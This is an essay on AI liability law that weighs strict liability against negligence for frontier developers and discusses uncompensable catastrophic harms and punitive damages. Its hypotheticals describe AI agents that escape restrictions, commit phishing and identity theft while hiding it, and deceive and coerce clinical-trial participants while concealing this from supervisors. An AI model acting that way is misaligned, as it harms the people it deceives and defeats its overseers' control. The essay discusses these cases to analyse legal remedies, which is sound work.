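Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 million for each model it releases and cuts the expected harm to strangers from $8 million to $5 million. No other precaution is worth its cost. Under strict liability, the developer takes the precaution because it spends $1 million to save $3 million in expected damages. Under negligence, the developer also takes the precaution, because doing so cuts its expected damages from $8 million to zero. Both rules can lead the developer to take due care, provided the court judges the precaution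 correctly.

The rules have different effects on the remaining 5, the residual risk. Suppose the developer would earn 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 from successive releases, after paying for the precaution.

| Release | Developer's gain | Expected harm to strangers | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 5 | −3 |

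Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm, so it makes all five releases. It gains 30 and strangers lose 25, for a net gain of 5. Under strict liability, each release costs the developer 5 in expected damages, so it stops after the third. The three releases bring in 24 and cause 15 in harm, for a net gain of 9.

Shavell's general proof works the same way. Let x be the level of care, y the level of activity, a(x, y) the value of the activity to the person doing it, and l(x) the expected harm from each unit of activity. The net gain to society is a(x, y) − y·l(x). A strictly liable person keeps this amount, so the choices that are best for them are also best for society. A person who has met the negligence standard keeps all of a(x, y), so they increase their activity until more would bring them no further benefit. In Shavell's example, careful drivers will go out on a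 whim, even though every trip puts pedestrians at some risk.

Businesses pass these incentives on to customers through prices. Under negligence, competing taxi firms set fares that cover fuel and wages but not the injuries that careful drivers cause, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected cost of those injuries, and people take fewer. But if the people at risk are the customers and they understand the risk, they will consider it when deciding whether to buy under either rule. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger when the activity endangers people who aren't customers.

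So far the example assumes that only the developer can reduce the risk. If pedestrians could also prevent accidents by walking less, strict liability would give them too little reason to do so. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the victim's losses can get both activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The better rule then depends on whose activity is more important to reduce. On this basis, Shavell explained that the law singles out tigers and explosives for strict liability because their owners do something distinctive and dangerous, while the victims are usually just going about their lives. People exposed to an engineered disease are in the same position.

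The argument ignores legal costs. It also assumes that the developer's releases bring no external benefits, that the developer can pay for the harm it causes, and that it estimates this harm reasonably well. A developer that wrongly estimates the expected harm at 3 will make the fourth release even under strict liability. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a digest of a 1980 article by the economist Mario Rizzo, he thought such uncertainty made efficiency an impossible goal for tort law but still preferred strict liability to negligence.

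### What courts don't check

Judges usually leave the activity level out of negligence because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. Negligence also leaves out any precaution that a court can't assess. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm must pay for any crane accident, it may buy a safer one. Under negligence, it may keep the old crane because it expects a claimant would struggle to prove that the machine needed replacing.

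For frontier AI, the most important precaution that negligence fails to encourage may be safety research. Shavell noted in 1980 that firms will invest too little in such research if courts don't consider it when they judge care, and Weil makes the same argument about AI developers. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, but negligence requires only well-established practices, so a developer gains little in court by discovering better ones.

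Suppose that $6 million of research would lower the expected harm from each release in the table from $5 million to $2 million. A strictly liable developer would pay for the research, since it would save $9 million on the first three releases alone. It would then also make the fourth release, because the $4 million gain would now exceed the expected harm. The net social gain would rise from $9 million to $14 million after subtracting the cost of the research. Under negligence, the developer would save nothing by doing research that no court expected of it. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* also argues that a form of enterprise liability can encourage safety innovation better than negligence, though only under certain conditions and not for financial or legal advice.

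### Harm that no known precaution prevents

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects a further gap in negligence law because courts will ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

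In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this to emergent model behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. He argues that in such cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. One can describe a release as too much activity or as carelessness in releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. He cites *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, to give a stronger warning, or not to sell the drug at all. He also cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v Stone* that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer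 that defended a release by saying it couldn't reduce the danger would invite the jury to award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

These cases show that releasing a model can be negligent, but they suggest that only a very bad decision to release would qualify. The Pennsylvania court described a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone". Miss Stone lost her case because the Lords thought the chance of a ball hitting somebody in the road was too small. Neither case would help a judge distinguish the third release in the table, which does slightly more good than harm, from the fourth, which does slightly more harm than good. The judge would need accurate figures for both the developer's gain and the expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer makes that comparison, and the court only has to measure the actual harm and decide what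 caused it.

Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore the stronger one when a release is plainly unjustified. Suppose a developer's tests show that an agent escapes its restrictions in one run out of fifty. Nobody knows why, but the developer offers the agent to power stations anyway. A jury could easily find that negligent. Shavell's theory allows for this, since he expected courts to consider the activity level whenever they could easily determine what it should be.

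Weil's argument is the stronger one when the decision is close or concerns quantity. A developer decides whether to release an agent, how many copies to run, and how many customers to give it to. A court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for running 11,000 copies but not for running 10,000.

Weil is also right that negligence law leaves the loss with the victim when a release was justified and the harm was unpreventable. But the incentive argument gives him less support in these cases. A strictly liable developer would still have made the first three releases in the table. Having to pay for the harm they caused gives it a reason to look for new precautions, but doesn't change its decision to release. And a developer that had no idea this kind of harm was possible could not have taken it into account under either rule.

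Ramakrishnan adds that he found no lawsuit in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence against Weil, because a developer whose model did something unpreventable would probably say the same, and would win if the jury believed the claim. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose different liability rules for different uses of AI and types of harm, which seems sensible when so much depends on the facts.

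### Proving what happened inside a laboratory

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The injured person must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil argues that this will be hard because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings.

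Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not search for a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. A federal appeals court made the shipowner pay in full, though nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor. But a claimant needs strong evidence of carelessness, which outsiders may struggle to get. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the experts who could explain a developer's records used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the model caused the harm.

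Negligence suits have the advantage of making companies' conduct public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. If the family did not have to prove fault, they would have less reason to investigate how the company made its decision. Such investigations matter because, according to studies Ramakrishnan cites, bad publicity deters companies more than damages do, and evidence from private lawsuits has helped to start car recalls.

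Claimants would still have reason to investigate a company's conduct under strict liability. Evidence of serious misconduct can win them punitive damages, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly.

Either rule may discourage a developer from looking for risks. Under negligence, a worrying test result can show that the developer knew of a danger and ignored it. Under strict liability, the same result can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

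Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of damage. Testing for the flaw costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $2 million. If victims can always trace the damage to the model, a strictly liable developer expects to pay $5 million if it doesn't test and $1.2 million if it does, so it tests. If victims can trace the damage only one time in ten, the expected cost of not testing falls to $500,000, so the developer doesn't test.

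Ramakrishnan thinks this problem could even lead a strictly liable developer to publish a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can log what users do with it, but after a cyberattack with a published model, the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court could at least find the developer careless for choosing the more dangerous kind of release without good reason. This is a serious objection to relying on strict liability for published weights. It is weaker for hosted models with good logs, because there a strictly liable developer has to pay for harm even if it didn't know about the risk. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order extra damages from developers that fail to look for the harm they cause or to disclose it, which they could do under either rule.

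### Presuming negligence when a model malfunctions

Ramakrishnan would deal with the problem of proof by changing negligence law. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court lets the jury infer carelessness from certain accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan would let juries draw the same inference when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide or by confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. He reasons that the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

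He offers two versions of the rule. In the milder one, a jury can find the developer negligent from the malfunction alone, but doesn't have to. In the stronger one, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. He also suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, and the other covers conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety.

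How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how well developers can prevent malfunctions by taking care. Suppose that one developer in five is careless, that all have equally many users, and that careless developers' models malfunction three times as often as careful ones' do. If a model malfunctions, the chance that its developer was careless rises from 20% to about 43%. The developer was still probably careful. The more often careful developers' models malfunction, the closer the stronger version comes to making them pay because they can't prove their care.

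Another difficulty is how to define a malfunction. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) discusses a product-liability test under which a product malfunctions if it departs from its maker's intentions. Developers give AI systems goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so by this test every crash and every harmful answer is a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

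Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids most of this tax because it judges what the model did rather than what its developer intended, and it gives careful developers a defense. Geistfeld's own solution is to rely on consumer expectations. He argues that people who were adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of risk. This works better for customers than for strangers, who received no warning.

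The presumption helps victims who can't prove negligence that did occur, but not those whose injuries reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing e-mails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so a careful user would neither prevent the thefts nor notice them. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could still win by proving that it had been careful too. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, the developer would have to pay once the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

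### Deterrence and the victim's claim

Incentives explain why it may be useful to make a careful developer pay, but not why the money should go to the person its model hurt. In the table, the developer stops after the third release because each further one would cost it 5. It would stop at the same point if it paid the 5 to the government as a tax.

Shavell noted that a tax on activity, combined with a negligence rule, could get the activity levels of both injurers and victims right, which no liability rule can do alone. Drivers would pay a tax on every mile, and pedestrians hit by careful drivers would bear their own losses, which would give pedestrians a reason to walk less. This would be an improvement if deterrence were all that mattered, but most people would find it perverse to collect money for the injuries that driving causes and give none of it to the injured pedestrians.

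Deterrence provides a practical reason to pay victims. They usually know they have been hurt, and the prospect of damages encourages them to find out who did it and sue. But on this account, damages are a kind of reward for enforcing the law. A victim would have a legal right to the money only because her lawsuit was useful, and if government inspectors could find and charge developers more cheaply, the reason to pay her would disappear. The court would be using her suit, but this would not wrong her, since she chose to sue and receives compensation.

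Making a careful developer pay under strict liability is more like charging a motorist to drive into a crowded city than like jailing an innocent man to frighten criminals. The developer might complain that the court is using it as it would use the innocent man, but the comparison is mostly unfair because he suffers for other people's crimes. The developer, like the motorist, has done nothing wrong but pays for the results of its own activity, at a price it knew beforehand and could have avoided.

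Still, calling the payment a price treats the harm as one of the developer's costs, an assumption Coase had questioned. Shavell called it "folklore" that Coase's point makes the idea of harm ambiguous, because one can ask whose activity is more worth controlling. A court can use that question to decide whose behaviour to change, but the victim's claim then depends on the answer. If a blaster's neighbours could move away more cheaply than the blaster could stop, deterrence would be a reason to leave the loss with them, even if they had lived there all their lives. People endangered by an engineered disease have nowhere to move, so deterrence and fairness are more likely to support the same result.

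Deterrence also can't justify making a developer pay under a rule it had no reason to expect. Weil writes that companies' decisions depend on the liability they expect, not on the award of damages itself, which is partly why he would like legislatures to set the rule in advance. Suppose that in 2027 a court declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous for the first time, and orders a careful developer to pay for harm from a model it released in 2025. The order may influence later releases, but it can't have influenced that one. The developer could fairly object that it was paying mainly as a warning to others. The victim can reply that the risk the developer imposed on her was just as one-sided in 2025, but only if her claim rests on that one-sided risk and not on deterrence alone.

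## Harms that cannot be compensated

The trial judge in the Brooklyn case awarded Ann Spano about $4,400, which could have paid to repair her garage. No award could compensate Annie Harten, whom the flying stump killed at Irvington. Every ground for strict liability discussed so far leads to a payment by the person who took the risk. But many of the harms people fear most from frontier AI are uncompensable, meaning that no payment can make them good.

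### Death, mass harm and extinction

Some harms cannot be compensated. If a model tells a man that a poisonous mushroom is safe and he dies from eating it, the model's developer cannot compensate him, however much money it has.

Other losses can be replaced, but they cost more than the defendant can pay. Suppose an AI agent wrecks $200 billion of electrical equipment. Factories can rebuild the equipment, and its owners are alive to receive the money, but a developer with $5 billion can pay them only two and a half cents on the dollar. A richer defendant could pay in full, though some disasters might be too large even for governments. Tran writes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that catastrophic AI harms that cross borders would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy them.

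After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay, to receive payment or to run a court. Here even unlimited money would be useless.

An engineered pandemic could cause losses that are both irreplaceable and too large for anyone to pay for. These are separate problems, because a large enough fund would replace wrecked equipment but would not compensate for deaths.

Tort law has long had trouble compensating for death. In medieval England the right to sue died with the victim, as Keating recounts in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*. A statute of 1846 let dependent relatives claim the money that the victim would probably have provided, and American states copied it. But almost everywhere in the United States, the defendant still pays nothing for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Between 1984 and 1993, New York City juries awarded an average of over $1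 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for damage short of death. Keating thinks this is consistent, since no sum would restore a dead person to her earlier position. It also means that the threat of damages is weakest against death, the harm people have most reason to fear.

### New means or other satisfactions

Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, points out that a government may do some things to people without compensating them, such as closing an unsafe factory. It may do other things only with compensation, and some things not even then. Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation to explain why payment sometimes fails to make an act permissible. One gives people new means to the same ends, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. The other offers different satisfactions that leave them as well off overall, such as a Mediterranean cruise after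 a bereavement.

An economist may see no important difference if the person ends up equally well off. Goodin objects that the cruise makes the widow exchange one part of her life for another without asking her. He compares this to someone selling your house behind your back. Even if the seller got an excellent price, which you might have accepted if he had reached you, you still have a complaint because you never agreed.

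When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what sum would compensate them for moving away, 8% said no sum would. Goodin doubts that they would have been worse off if they had moved and received £5 million. He thinks they meant money could not replace things like the friends they would lose.

He concludes that prevention is better than compensation when people stand to lose something irreplaceable. Suppose a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that she values avoiding the disease at $100,000. She might still sensibly insure herself only for her medical bills, because a larger payout would not give her back a healthy breast. People can therefore value avoiding a loss far more than they would value a payment afterwards.

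Death is an extreme case because no payment can restore the victim's life or give her other satisfactions in its place. Money can sometimes still serve one of the victim's purposes after she dies. If Annie Harten had been supporting a younger sister, damages could have paid for the sister's keep. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes payments that express regret from payments that only make up for a loss, and a bereaved family might care more about the regret than the money.

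A large disaster can also destroy things people share. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that neither of Goodin's kinds of compensation is adequate for residents of small island states who lose their homeland, and that offering them other satisfactions may add to the harm. The survivors of a ruined city would have a similar complaint, even if each received a cheque for a new house.

Goodin accepts that a government may have other good reasons to build the airport. He denies only that compensation can justify what it does to residents who lose something irreplaceable. His argument concerns losses that a government inflicts deliberately, and he leaves open whether people may impose a *risk* of such a loss. A frontier AI developer does not intend to kill anyone, so its case falls under the question of risk, which Goodin does not settle.

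### When damages exceed the developer's assets

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes, so the threat of larger damages doesn't affect it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the loss and y the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. If y is less than L, a risk-neutral injurer under strict liability will in effect minimise x + p(x)y instead, and so take too little care.

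Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might do $200 billion of damage. Without extra precautions, the chance of this disaster is 2%. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. Ignoring the small effect of this spending on the developer's assets, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
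|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic (10) | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced (50) | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive (200) | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

For society, each improvement is worth its cost, and the comprehensive regime is the best. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so it stops at the basic regime. The advanced regime would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion, but it would cost the developer another $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million. Because the developer's assets are a fortieth of the possible harm, it will spend a dollar on safety only if that dollar prevents at least $40 of expected harm.

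Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better in such cases. This developer's precautions make the disaster less likely under either rule, but under negligence they may also excuse the developer if the disaster happens. Its lawyers can then tell the managers that following best practice offers some protection against bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

His figures only partly support him. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. But a court that weighed costs and benefits correctly would require the comprehensive regime, and the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a liability of at most $100 million. It would instead keep the basic regime and let a court find it negligent, so requiring the comprehensive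 regime would result in less safety than requiring the advanced one.

Uncertainty about the verdict weakens the incentive further. Suppose a jury would certainly reject the basic regime but might accept the advanced one. The developer will pay for the advanced regime only if it thinks the jury is more than 60% likely to accept it.

The argument for negligence is stronger when the developer is richer and its choice affects the size of the disaster. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the larger profit. If it has $500 billion, its expected loss is $5 billion either way. Under negligence, if the safer release raised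 its chance of escaping liability by 20 percentage points, that would be worth $1 billion, which could outweigh the extra profit.

Shavell proved that negligence leads injurers to take proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does. In the example with the three regimes, a developer with more than $30 billion to lose would adopt the comprehensive regime under a negligence rule that required it, but under strict liability it would do so only if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Negligence's advantage is modest and depends on the model. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan extend the model to more realistic cases and find that negligence may lead to less care than strict liability.

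Limited assets also encourage people to do dangerous things they shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose the developer with $5 billion expects to earn $300 million from a release that benefits nobody else. Even with the comprehensive regime, the release would cost society $400 million. Under strict liability the developer would still go ahead, because it would expect to lose only $60 million. A negligence rule that covered only precautions wouldn't stop the release either.

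### Why market value is not a compensation fund

Some frontier developers are worth far more than $5 billion. If the stock market valued one at $1.75 trillion, it would be worth almost nine times the harm in Ramakrishnan's example, so it may seem that it could easily pay.

But market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and much of it reflects profits that investors expect in later years. If the company's model did $200 billion of damage, investors would abandon many of those expectations. The company could sell new shares to compensate the victims, but only at whatever price investors would pay after the disaster. The victims normally couldn't collect from shareholders, who risk only what they have invested, and lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid from those assets first. Suppose the company had raised $80 billion by selling shares before the disaster.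 Even if it had spent none of that money, it could pay the victims only 40 cents on the dollar from it.

Market value matters more for incentives. If a disaster would wipe out $1.75 trillion of shareholders' wealth, managers who care about the share price have much more to lose than the victims could collect. In the three-regime example, such managers would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability.

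But a pandemic could exceed even that sum. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* uses a figure of $5 million a life to illustrate how regulators put a price on safety. At that rate, 350,000 deaths would equal the company's whole market value, and ten million deaths would come to $50 trillion. Managers who thought only of the share price would have no more reason to prevent the ten million deaths than the 350,000.

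### Can strict liability make the risk fair?

Richer developers would still leave the problem of irreplaceable loss. The main argument that strict liability fails here has four steps:

1. It is unfair to expose strangers to a residual risk for one's own purposes unless something answers their complaint.
2. Strict liability answers their complaint by ensuring that anyone who suffers harm gets full compensation.
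3. For some of the harm that a frontier model might do, nobody can receive full compensation.
4. Strict liability therefore cannot make it fair to impose the risk of that harm.

This conclusion does not establish that the developer must stop. Something other than compensation might answer the complaint, as Goodin allowed for the airport.

People who defend strict liability only for its incentives will reject the second step, because they never thought that payment made a risk fair. Others may think that developers owe strangers only a duty to pay. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, criticises Keating for describing strict liability this way, as a duty to compensate without a duty not to harm. The criticism matters for uncompensable harm because a developer that also has a duty not to harm people still has it when it can't pay. If developers owed strangers only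 payment, they would have no duty left to breach when payment was impossible, so the worst disasters would involve the least wrong, which is very hard to believe.

### Blasting also kills people

Blasting killed Annie Harten, but it is still legal. If a risk were unfair whenever compensation might fail, the law would have to ban blasting, mining and driving. Something other than guaranteed compensation must make it acceptable to expose people to a small chance of death, and it might also make the risks of frontier AI acceptable.

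A low probability of death might justify allowing an activity even though the dead cannot be compensated. Suppose blasting at a quarry exposes each of its 200 neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death every year. Most people accept larger risks than that for small conveniences. If frontier AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be a thousand times the yearly risk to the quarry's neighbours, and this justification for blasting would not extend to AI.

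When the probability of death is low, a developer could also pay people for the risk before anyone is hurt. At $5 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $5, and paying that to eight billion people would cost $40 billion. At one in a thousand, the cost would be $40 trillion, and many people would want more than the standard rate to accept so large a risk. The developer would also need their agreement, since otherwise it would be forcing them to sell their safety. People not yet born could neither agree nor receive the money.

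Suppose that the chance of extinction from AI is only one in a million. Each person then has the same complaint as each of the quarry's neighbours. But the expected number of deaths is 8,000 for AI and 0.0002 for the quarry, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Anyone who thinks that numbers matter will want a much stronger justification for the AI risk, while someone who compares only individual complaints would have to treat the two risks alike. Comparing only individual complaints seems too narrow a way to judge a risk to everyone, because it ignores how many people have the complaint.

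Scale also matters because a community that survives can look after its members. When a blast kills someone, other people can support her family, share the cost of doing so, hold the blaster to account and change the rules. If a disaster kills 100 people in a country of 340 million, paying each victim's family $1 million would cost each survivor about 29 cents. If it kills a tenth of the population, there are nine survivors for each death, and the same payment would cost each of them about $111,000. Extinction would leave no one to pay, hold anyone to account or change the rules.

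Pooling also works best when accidents are independent. A thousand quarries will have a fairly steady number of accidents each year, so people who escape harm can support those who don't. That isn't possible when a single disaster harms everyone at once.

The example of blasting therefore weakens the main argument but doesn't defeat it. Compensation is only part of the reason people may impose small risks of death, so such a risk can be permissible without it. But much of the rest of the reason is that the risk to each person is low and the community survives, and a frontier AI developer can't rely on either if its model might kill a large part of humanity.

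### Avoiding harm before repairing it

Keating gives another reason why blasting is legal. A court can't forbid accidents, only the activities that lead to them, and banning every activity that sometimes kills would leave nearly everyone worse off. Tort law therefore relies on damages, although they can't repair the worst injuries. Keating concludes that the law also needs direct regulation, with stricter precautions against irreparable harm. Keating's earlier article, *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, similarly argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild and repairable ones.

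Keating thinks it was right to minimise the total damage to the ship and the dock at Duluth. Stricter precautions were unnecessary because both were replaceable and the shipowner could compensate the dock's owner afterwards. Compensation cannot make up for serious bodily harm, so fairness requires stricter precautions beforehand. Two standards in American statutes can require more precaution than a cost-benefit comparison would. The Clean Air Act requires the greatest achievable reduction in certain pollutants, which Keating understands as reducing the risk as far as possible without destroying the activity. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 goes further, requiring "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from pesticides on food.

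Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer could spend $600 million on a fourth safety regime that would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. It would cost $400 million more than the comprehensive regime and reduce the expected harm by only $180 million, so it would fail a cost-benefit test. The feasibility standard would require it if frontier development could continue despite the expense. The safety standard would forbid the release if a significant risk remained.

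Critics call such standards irrational because, at $5 million a life, the extra $400 million would save the equivalent of 36 lives here but 80 if spent on other safety measures. Keating answers that serious injury damages a person's ability to pursue any aims, while few benefits increase that ability to the same degree. The developer also has a duty to the people it endangers, which it can't meet by helping someone else. Priel (2019), in *Do societies prioritize harm prevention?*, disputes that a principle of prioritizing harm prevention rationally guides the law.

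Keating's reply is convincing when a developer wants to save money or release a model sooner, but less so when the model would save lives. Keating counts disease among the physical harms and accepts that a sufficiently important gain can justify a significant risk. A developer whose model would help to cure a common cancer could therefore argue that delay also leaves people to die. This argument justifies the risk of a medical model, but perhaps not the risk of a model that can also plan attacks on power stations.

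The feasibility standard also has a weakness when the possible harm is extinction, because it assumes that the activity should continue. If the best feasible precautions left a 1% chance of killing everyone, the standard would allow the developer to proceed. Accepting the remaining risk may be tolerable when a factory endangers some of its workers, but the safety standard fits Keating's reasons better when the risk is to everybody.

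### What the five grounds imply when nobody can pay

If a developer causes a disaster, that is a reason to make it pay compensation afterwards. If compensation would be impossible, the causal ground implies almost nothing about whether the developer may go ahead. Courts can sometimes intervene before the harm occurs. According to Open Casebook, a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether money could repair the harm, and danger to life or limb is a common example of harm that it couldn't. But a claimant would usually have to show that the harm was likely, which is difficult when the chance of catastrophe is small. Honoré's version of the ground implies a little more. He thought it fair to hold people responsible for the results of their bad luck because they could expect to win more often than they lost. That justification fails for a risk that could end everyone's chance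 of future wins.

If strict liability is justified by one-sided risk, harms that cannot be compensated call for stricter precaution. Fletcher denied that the people at risk were entitled to stop the activity, but he treated compensation as a substitute for equal security. Without that substitute, the developer can respect their claim to equal security only by reducing the risk. If no precaution reduces it enough, the natural conclusion is prohibition, though Fletcher did not draw it. On his account, the risk of extinction is one-sided even though the developer's own staff would die too, because he compared the risks that people impose on one another, and a farmer in Kenya imposes no such risk on the developer. Under Hansson's test, the exchange might be fair without a promise of compensation if the farmer received a fair share of the benefits, but the developer would have to show that he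 did.

Arguments that ground strict liability in benefit have different implications for harms that can't be compensated. Bramwell wanted to suppress machines that didn't earn enough to cover their damage. That test works for an engine that burns hay every year, but a model with a small chance of a huge disaster may be profitable for years before it causes one. Meanwhile its owners keep the gains from a gamble whose losses would fall mostly on others, which is what Epstein objected to. On Abbas's stricter argument, if a company wrongs its neighbours by knowingly endangering them for profit, and only payment removes the wrong, then a company that can't pay may not start the activity. Enterprise liability and loss-spreading don't apply here, because a ruined company has no customers to share the loss.

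Conditional permission gives the most direct argument for prohibition. If the developer may impose the risk only on condition that it pays for the harm, and it can't pay, then it may not impose the risk. The case of the *Reynolds* supports this. The crew were allowed to save the ship by damaging the dock, but few people would think it permissible to save it by crushing a watchman and paying his widow. A developer would then need permission from another source, and the most plausible one is a public authority acting for the people at risk. Governments already license nuclear plants, whose worst accidents could also cause more damage than the owner could pay for. But no single government represents everyone whom human extinction would kill, so many countries would have to authorise the risk together. They would also need a strong enough reason to justify it, since a vote alone doesn't make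 a bad risk fair to the people it harms.

The incentive ground implies regulation, with precautions as strict as the expected harm warrants, and supports prohibition only when the expected harm exceeds the benefits. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar practical conclusion from the general limits of liability, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. For extinction, the calculation depends heavily on the probability. If we count only people now alive and value each life at $5 million, the expected loss is $40 billion at a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $40 trillion at one in a thousand. The benefits of a very useful model might exceed the smaller figure, but are unlikely to exceed the larger one.

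Nobody can measure the probability of such a harm well. Strict liability usually leaves the developer to estimate it, but when no court could ever make the developer compensate for the harm, a public authority has to make the estimate before the developer takes the risk.

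## Remedies for risks that ordinary damages cannot cover

Weil would have a jury estimate the risk of catastrophe after a smaller accident has shown that a model is dangerous. The developer would pay punitive damages at that point for having run the risk, since no court could collect damages for the catastrophe itself.

### Paying for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm. The harm could have been much worse if the system had concealed its faults until it had a more ambitious goal than finishing a trial.

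Weil supposes that the jury finds a 0.2% chance that deploying this system would have caused a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion. The company would pay $10 million in compensation and another $2 billion in punitive damages, which comes to $20 million in punitive damages for each participant.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

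S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one claimant's punitive damages, and N is the uncompensable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected when it trained or deployed the model. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is the total compensable loss expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury also reduce the uncompensable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by a tenth. EA is the average of EP over all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial, each participant has a hundredth of the total loss and EP is the same for all of them, so each receives a hundredth of the $2 billion.

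The formula is ambiguous about CT. In the clinical trial, Weil uses the loss that actually occurred, but "expected" loss could also mean the loss foreseen beforehand, allowing for the chance that no accident happens. Suppose that chance was 95%. If the company pays $2 billion only in the one case out of twenty where an accident occurs, it expects to pay $100 million for a $2 billion risk. On the second reading, CT is only $500,000 and the punitive damages rise to $40 billion, so the company expects to pay the full $2 billion. Only this reading achieves Weil's aim that companies should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

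It also makes the awards enormous. Weil considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, which is roughly the figure American regulators use and twice Keating's, the expected loss across eight billion people is $80 billion. If the same conduct had only a 1% chance of causing an accident someone could sue over, the award would have to be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay.

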